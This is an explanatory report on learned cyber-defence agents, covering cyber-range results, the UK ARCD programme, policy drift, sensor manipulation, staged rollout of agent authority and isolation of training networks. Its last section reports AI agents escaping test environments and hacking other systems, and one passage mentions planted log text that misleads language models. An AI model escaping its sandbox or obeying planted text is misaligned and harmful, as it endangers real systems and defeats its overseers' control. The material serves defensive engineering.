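Against the exploratory attacker, the better policy's average penalty was 2,278 points lower than that of doing nothing, but its standard deviation was 4,745. With thirty episodes split among four combinations of attacker and employees, each average covers only seven or eight episodes, so the standard error is around 1,700. The advantage over doing nothing could easily be due to chance, and the advantage over the rule is borderline.

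The people did much better than any learned policy. Even the worst of their five runs had a cost of 3,497, well below the policies' averages with employees present. Their advantage came from their responses, which had about a fifth of the cost of the better policy's responses. Against the exploratory attacker, they allowed about as much damage as the best automated defender, but against the guided attacker they allowed about 30% to 50% more than the rule and the learned policies. Their average total cost against the guided attacker was no better than that of doing nothing.

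### What went wrong in the cyber range

Nyberg and colleagues list the mistakes they made, several of which would be easy to repeat. In a number of early rounds, a fault left Lore barely attacking, and the researchers credited their defenders with the low damage. They found the fault only when they added the do-nothing defender and it did very well. After that, they started each day by running Lore with no defender to check that its attacks still worked.

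The simulated employees restarted machines that the defender had powered off. The researchers disabled their ability to turn machines on, although real employees would probably restart them too. Some commands never ran because the monitoring system's queues were full, but the defender's records still showed them as done. The machine where Lore started was mistakenly left without a monitoring program, so no defender could evict Lore, whereas a defender in the training simulator could shut the attacker out completely.

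Translating alerts into the simulator's terms also caused errors. The researchers matched monitoring rules to attack steps by hand, using a week of records from the same network with the same attacker and employees. They mapped most of the alerts they saw to some attack step, whatever had caused the alerts, which partly explains the false alarms. One type of step, an attempt to reach another subnet, never matched any event, so the defenders never saw it. A company would have to redo this translation for its own network, and the tested policies may have done better because the translation was made on the network where they were tested.

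### From PrimAITE to PalisAIDE

A larger UK effort to move agents towards real systems was the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, which the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded for four years until March 2025. The programme funded more than £20 million of research, according to the *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) from Frazer-Nash, the engineering company that led the development of agents.

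Agents first trained in PrimAITE, an open-source simulator from Dstl and the defence company QinetiQ. The best agent then moved to PalisAIDE, the programme's most realistic environment. Hicks and colleagues describe PalisAIDE as running on virtual machines and hardware, while Frazer-Nash describes it as a virtualised cyber range on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The agent therefore faced real software, but not a working military network.

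QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* reports that independent evaluators judged the agents by how well the network's users could meet their objectives with no attack, under attack, with the agent helping the network recover, and with the agent running when there was no attack. The last condition is easy to leave out, but it can determine whether an agent is worth having.

Suppose the payroll company, without an agent, completes 100% of its work on a normal day and 60% on a day with an attack. With an agent, it completes 85% on a day with an attack, but the agent's mistakes reduce the figure to 97% on a normal day. The agent therefore adds 25 percentage points on a day with an attack and loses 3 on every other day, so it helps overall only if attacks occur on more than about 11% of days. Most companies would benefit more from an agent that makes far fewer mistakes than from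 one that recovers better from attacks.

QinetiQ reports that moving agents from simulation to a live network exposed differences in how the two environments were configured, and that more varied training could make agents more robust. QinetiQ gives no scores. Hicks and colleagues cite a 2025 NATO paper in which James Short reports some success with the transfer after significant engineering effort.

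According to Frazer-Nash's newsletter, its team wrote scripts to build the cyber range automatically. It also extended ARCHON, a program that sits between an agent and its environment, supplies the agent with sensor data in a standard form and collects data for the evaluators. New code, called wrappers, let the same agent run in both PrimAITE and PalisAIDE. Nearly all of this work was on the connection between agent and network rather than on the learning algorithm.

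*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024) describes CAESAR, another ARCD project, which was built from the start as a paired simulator and emulator with actions taken from real security tools. The defender acts through Elastic, a commercial security program, and the attacker through Cobalt Strike, which professional testers use to imitate intruders. Training in the simulator was more than 1,000 times as fast as training on a real system. The team had recently moved agents into the emulator for the first time, but Miles doesn't report how well the agents performed there.

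### How a deployed agent goes out of date

A fixed policy can perform worse over time because the network around it changes. Suppose a software update makes the payroll company's detector fire in 15% of clean minutes instead of 5%. With the other figures from the earlier alert example unchanged, the chance that a workstation with two alerts in a row is compromised falls from 59% to 14%. Among 1,000 workstations, a policy that isolates after two alerts would cut off about 22 healthy ones instead of two or three.

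The company can catch this quickly by comparing the live alert rate with the rate the policy trained on. Its 40 workstations should produce about 120 false alarms an hour, but after the update they would produce about 360. The company can then correct the problem by following Hammar's cycle of taking new measurements, refitting the simulator and training the policy further.

Networks also gain and lose machines. Graph-based policies can accept a network of a new size, and so can the design in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, which condenses any network into a summary of fixed size and uses a fixed list of actions. A policy that accepts a new network may still defend it badly. Miles reports that his colleagues used a language model to write 80 synthetic networks averaging 24 computers, and that defenders did better on unfamiliar networks as the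 number of training networks increased.

New attack methods are harder to prepare for. Miles points out that military agents may have to run where there is little or no connection for updates. Their opponents also have the resources to invent attacks. BAE Systems, another company in the programme, therefore trained defenders against a succession of attackers, each trained to beat the defenders before it. The final defender is a weighted mixture of policies from different rounds of training.

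The measure of success was exploitability, which is how much an attacker gains by switching from its current methods to the best ones that further training can find. In CAGE 2, it fell from 39.52 to −12.50, meaning that the newly trained attacker did worse than the existing ones. Testing against a newly trained attacker is much more demanding than testing against a fixed script, but the result does not cover techniques missing from the simulator or attacks that the training failed to find.

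### Attackers who shape what the sensors report

An intruder can also manipulate what the defender observes. FARLAND, a 2021 training framework that Hicks and colleagues discuss, included attackers that did this as well as attackers that only tried to break in. The planted log text that misleads language models is another example of this problem.

A version of this happened by accident in the Swedish cyber range. The exploratory attacker kept scanning and trying to connect to employees' workstations, even when it couldn't take them over. Each attempt could set off alerts, and the defenders had little choice but to block healthy workstations or tolerate the alerts. The rule's responses made up 83% of its total cost against this attacker. An intruder could do this deliberately to make the defender shut down machines the intruder couldn't access.

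If a company automatically retrains its agent each month in a simulator refitted to recent "normal" records, and an intruder raises the alert rate gradually, the next policy will treat the intruder's activity as normal. The company should therefore find the cause of a change in alert rates before training on the new records.

It helps to require evidence from two sensors before isolating a machine, provided the intruder can't influence both. The policy also needs protection. CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense* lists security against leaks, theft and compromise as a requirement for these systems. An intruder with a stolen copy could practise against it to find an attack it ignores, then use that attack on the live network.

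### Introducing the agent in stages

The results from the cyber range are a good reason to start with little authority, because the learned policies were worst at the thing people did best, which was ignoring false alarms. A company can increase the agent's authority in four stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Record what it would do, while analysts work as usual | Wrong proposals are rare enough to afford, and it catches most staged intrusions |
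| Recommendations | Propose actions to analysts, who decide | Analysts respond faster and still reject bad proposals |
| Limited reversible actions | Isolate a few workstations for a short time | Months within the limits, with less total disruption and damage than the playbook |
| Wider authority | Restore workstations and, later, act on servers | Continued monitoring, with a return to an earlier stage after major changes |

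Silent running, in which the agent proposes actions but doesn't take them, mostly measures false alarms. If the agent proposes four wrong isolations in four weeks, the best estimate is one a week, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 2.6. If each would cause half an hour of lost work, the upper limit is equivalent to 1.3 hours a week, which a company with 40 employees can probably accept.

Real intrusions are too rare to test whether the agent would catch them, so the company also needs authorised testers to stage some. Only the agent's first proposal in each incident is a fair test. After an analyst responds, the incident reflects the analyst's actions, so the agent's later proposals have the same weakness as proposals tested on a replayed recording.

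Once analysts start to see the agent's recommendations, they may approve them without checking. Testers can measure this by inserting proposals they know are wrong. If analysts approve 95% of the good proposals and 60% of the bad ones, their approval isn't much of a safeguard. Their reasons for rejecting proposals are also useful, because they often point to information missing from the agent's observations. According to Frazer-Nash, ARCD researchers tried different levels of autonomy with military users to see how these could build trust.

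At the next stage, the payroll company might let the agent isolate at most two workstations at a time and reconnect each after 30 minutes unless an analyst extends the isolation. Even if the agent malfunctions and keeps two machines offline all week, the company loses only 5% of its working hours. The program that runs the commands should enforce this limit and check that each command took effect, since some commands in the cyber range silently failed.

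Restoring a machine doesn't belong in this stage because it destroys recent work and evidence. An intruder could use up the agent's limit with decoy alerts or wait for the automatic reconnection, so the program should call an analyst whenever the agent reaches the limit.

It is best to widen the agent's authority one action and one group of machines at a time. Before it can act on the payroll server, testers who know how it works should challenge it with attacks missing from its training. After a major software update or network reorganisation, it should go back to running without acting until its alert rates and proposals look normal again. QinetiQ lists frameworks for accepting such agents as future work, so for now a company has to write its own criteria, preferably before it sees the results.

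### Isolating the training network

An emulated training network contains vulnerable software, working attack tools and sometimes agents learning to break in, so a route out of it would expose real systems to them. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. A language model that writes its own commands is not limited to a fixed menu of actions, as a small policy is. The training network should therefore have no connection to the company's network or the internet, and should contain no passwords that work elsewhere.
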